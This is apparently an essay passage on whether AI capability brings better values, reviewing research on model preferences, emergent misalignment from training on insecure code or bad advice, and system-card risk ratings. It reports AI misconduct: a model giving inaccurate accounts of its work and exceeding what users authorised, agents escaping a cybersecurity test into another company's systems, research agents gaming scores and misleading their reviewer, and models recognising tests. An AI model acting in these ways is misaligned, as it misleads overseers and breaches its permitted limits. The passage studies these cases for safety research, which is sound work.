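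The numbers depend on how the researchers worded the question. They asked which of two states of the world a model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option would die. GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities are much weaker when the wording makes this explicit.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises a deeper doubt about whether a model has a single ranking of options. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it has a single ranking, and the same kind of random noise affects every option, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Every model in the study broke this rule significantly, and the wording and order of the questions did not explain the violations. Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes be noisier than others, so their method can accommodate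 some violations. But a model may well have several rankings and switch between them.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether these preferences affect a model's work. They first repeated the choice test on seven models and again found coherent preferences, with scores that predicted 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was one that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the results without knowing which was which:

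| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could improve their work when a prompt urged them to, but the chance to bring about an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. The margin of error on the first figure runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any effect is probably small. Zhou and Ackerman mention other research in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused. We may therefore learn something from the choices in these tests about what a model will say, but they are weak evidence that it has goals it will work towards.

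Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful outcomes. The models did worse work toward those outcomes, so training in values, or something like it, may have affected their conduct here.

### Training a model to do harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment that made a capable model behave worse, and Nature published a version of the paper in 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

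Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour. A fairer estimate is the 6 per cent rate on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. As a control, the team trained another copy of the model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned.

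Schreiber and Goldstein saw the same contrast when they repeated the experiment on other models. They asked each of two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. The copy they had trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

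Other kinds of bad training have similar effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Bad advice also corrupted a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so the effect doesn't depend on refusal training.

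On one reading, these experiments support the orthogonality thesis, because they show how little it takes to give a capable model bad values. A few thousand examples were enough for GPT-4o. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites research that produced the effect in three other families of models, in one case by adding a single adapter of the smallest kind, which changes very little of the model.

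On another reading, these results show that good and bad traits come in bundles. Betley's team trained GPT-4o only to write insecure code, but it also became worse in many other ways. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks the model's activity into simpler patterns, and found one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The model seems to have learned to play a bad character, not just to make one kind of mistake. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

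Bundles can also help developers. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour to the model trained on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. If one good trait tends to bring others with it, developers don't have to teach each one separately. This gives some support to Railton and Heylighen, who thought that good values might come with the way a system learns about the human world. But the bundle links values to each other, not to intelligence, because a developer can make all of them better or worse without making the model more intelligent.

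The traits in these bundles are also only loosely connected. Misaligned models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the pattern from the model's internal activity before the bad training. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general malice, in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks.

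A model can also seem to have recovered when it has not. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of helpful and harmless conduct. They seemed well behaved in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers again when their instructions described them as coding assistants. These answers were more common in models trained with a larger share of insecure code.

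Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 other models they tested became misaligned in both of their training runs. The models that became misaligned usually learned to write insecure code first, so a developer could often prevent the problem by stopping training early. On average, they had learned 93 per cent of the task by the last point at which they still behaved well. These findings make emergent misalignment less of a practical danger, but even one such model shows that an AI can be capable and have bad values.

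### The newest models

Companies now assess the risk that a new model will act against its developers' intentions. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model, as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk higher than for models it released before Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 also rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

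The ratings have risen slightly as the models have become more capable. This doesn't mean that the models have worse values, because risk depends on what a model can do as well as what it is inclined to do, just as a strong man with a bad temper is more dangerous than a weak man with the same temper.

The verdict "very low" also deserves some caution. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the tests in an earlier model's assessment may not measure what they are meant to. The model may have recognised that it was being tested, and the models that helped judge it were very similar to it. A more intelligent model could be better at recognising tests, and would then look better behaved than it is.

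OpenAI's experience was less reassuring. In late September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permitted limits.

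GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample to the claim that every gain in capability brings better conduct, even when developers aim for both. But this example doesn't show that intelligence itself made the model behave worse, because training it to finish tasks may have taught it to ignore limits.

OpenAI detected these faults and withheld the model, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a careful breeder. But companies don't always keep this kind of control during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete their assignment.

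### Using AI to improve AI

Intelligence can also help people who want better-behaved models. Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to fix ten faults in other models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and bias. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a way to train the faulty model, tried it for about half an hour on one computer chip, and used the score to plan their next attempt.

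The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that started at 60 out of 100 and reached 80 had closed half of the gap to a perfect score. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of about 0.62 but a geometric mean of about 0.34, so an agent couldn't do well by mastering two tests and neglecting the third. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

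The agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the researchers compared the agents' ideas with those of 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, since they could try again after each failure and the people could not.

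In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's training in good conduct. After 60 hours and about 2,400 training examples, it scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

These results fit the prediction that intelligence helps an agent do good if someone has already given it a good aim. Chen and colleagues chose the faults, wrote the tests and set the rules. A person who reversed the scores could use much the same process to look for ways to make models more deceptive.

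Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan.

The approach also works only for faults that people know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where people can't easily check the work, automated research might contain serious errors that neither the human researchers nor the agents notice. The researchers would then be confident that an unsafe new model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work.

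### An experiment to isolate capability

To find out whether intelligence improves values, researchers would have to vary a model's capability while holding its training in values fixed. They could build a series of models, from weak to strong, and make three copies of each. One copy would get training in good conduct, another would get training in bad conduct, and the third would get neither. Every model in a group would learn from the same examples. The researchers would then put all the models in new situations where misconduct pays, and compare the results:

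| Training | If more intelligence guarantees better values | If intelligence only serves the values a model has |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Stronger models behave better | Stronger models do good more skilfully |
| None | Stronger models behave better | No consistent trend |
| Bad | Stronger models behave better | Stronger models do harm more skilfully |

The models with bad training would provide the most useful evidence. Good conduct in the first group could come from the training, and even the untrained copies would have absorbed some values from human writing. If stronger models overcame training that pushed them towards cruelty, their improvement would be much harder to explain unless intelligence contributed to it.

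Such an experiment would be difficult to run well. A stronger model may learn more from the same examples, so the same training might not give every model equally strong values. Researchers could reduce this problem by first matching the models on simple tests of their learned values. The researchers would also need to prevent the stronger models from recognising the tests.

None of the studies described here made this comparison. Wang and Chen, with their colleagues, did something closer to the reverse by changing a model's behavior while leaving its capability roughly unchanged. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of different capability, but different companies had trained them in different ways.

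Schreiber and Goldstein came closest to testing whether intelligence protects a model against bad training. They trained models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, on the same insecure code. Size is a rough measure of capability. The larger models tended to become more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67), and the only two that did so in both runs had more than 200 billion parameters. If intelligence protected models, we would expect the opposite.

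But the models started with different values, and those that behaved better at the start tended to deteriorate more. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 are the same size, but only one had been through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training on insecure code left the assistant 3.1 points worse on a ten-point scale than training on secure code in one run, and 4.4 points worse in the other. For the version without assistant training, the differences were only 1.3 and 2.3 points. Size can't explain this gap, so the models' earlier training may also account for part of the correlation with size.
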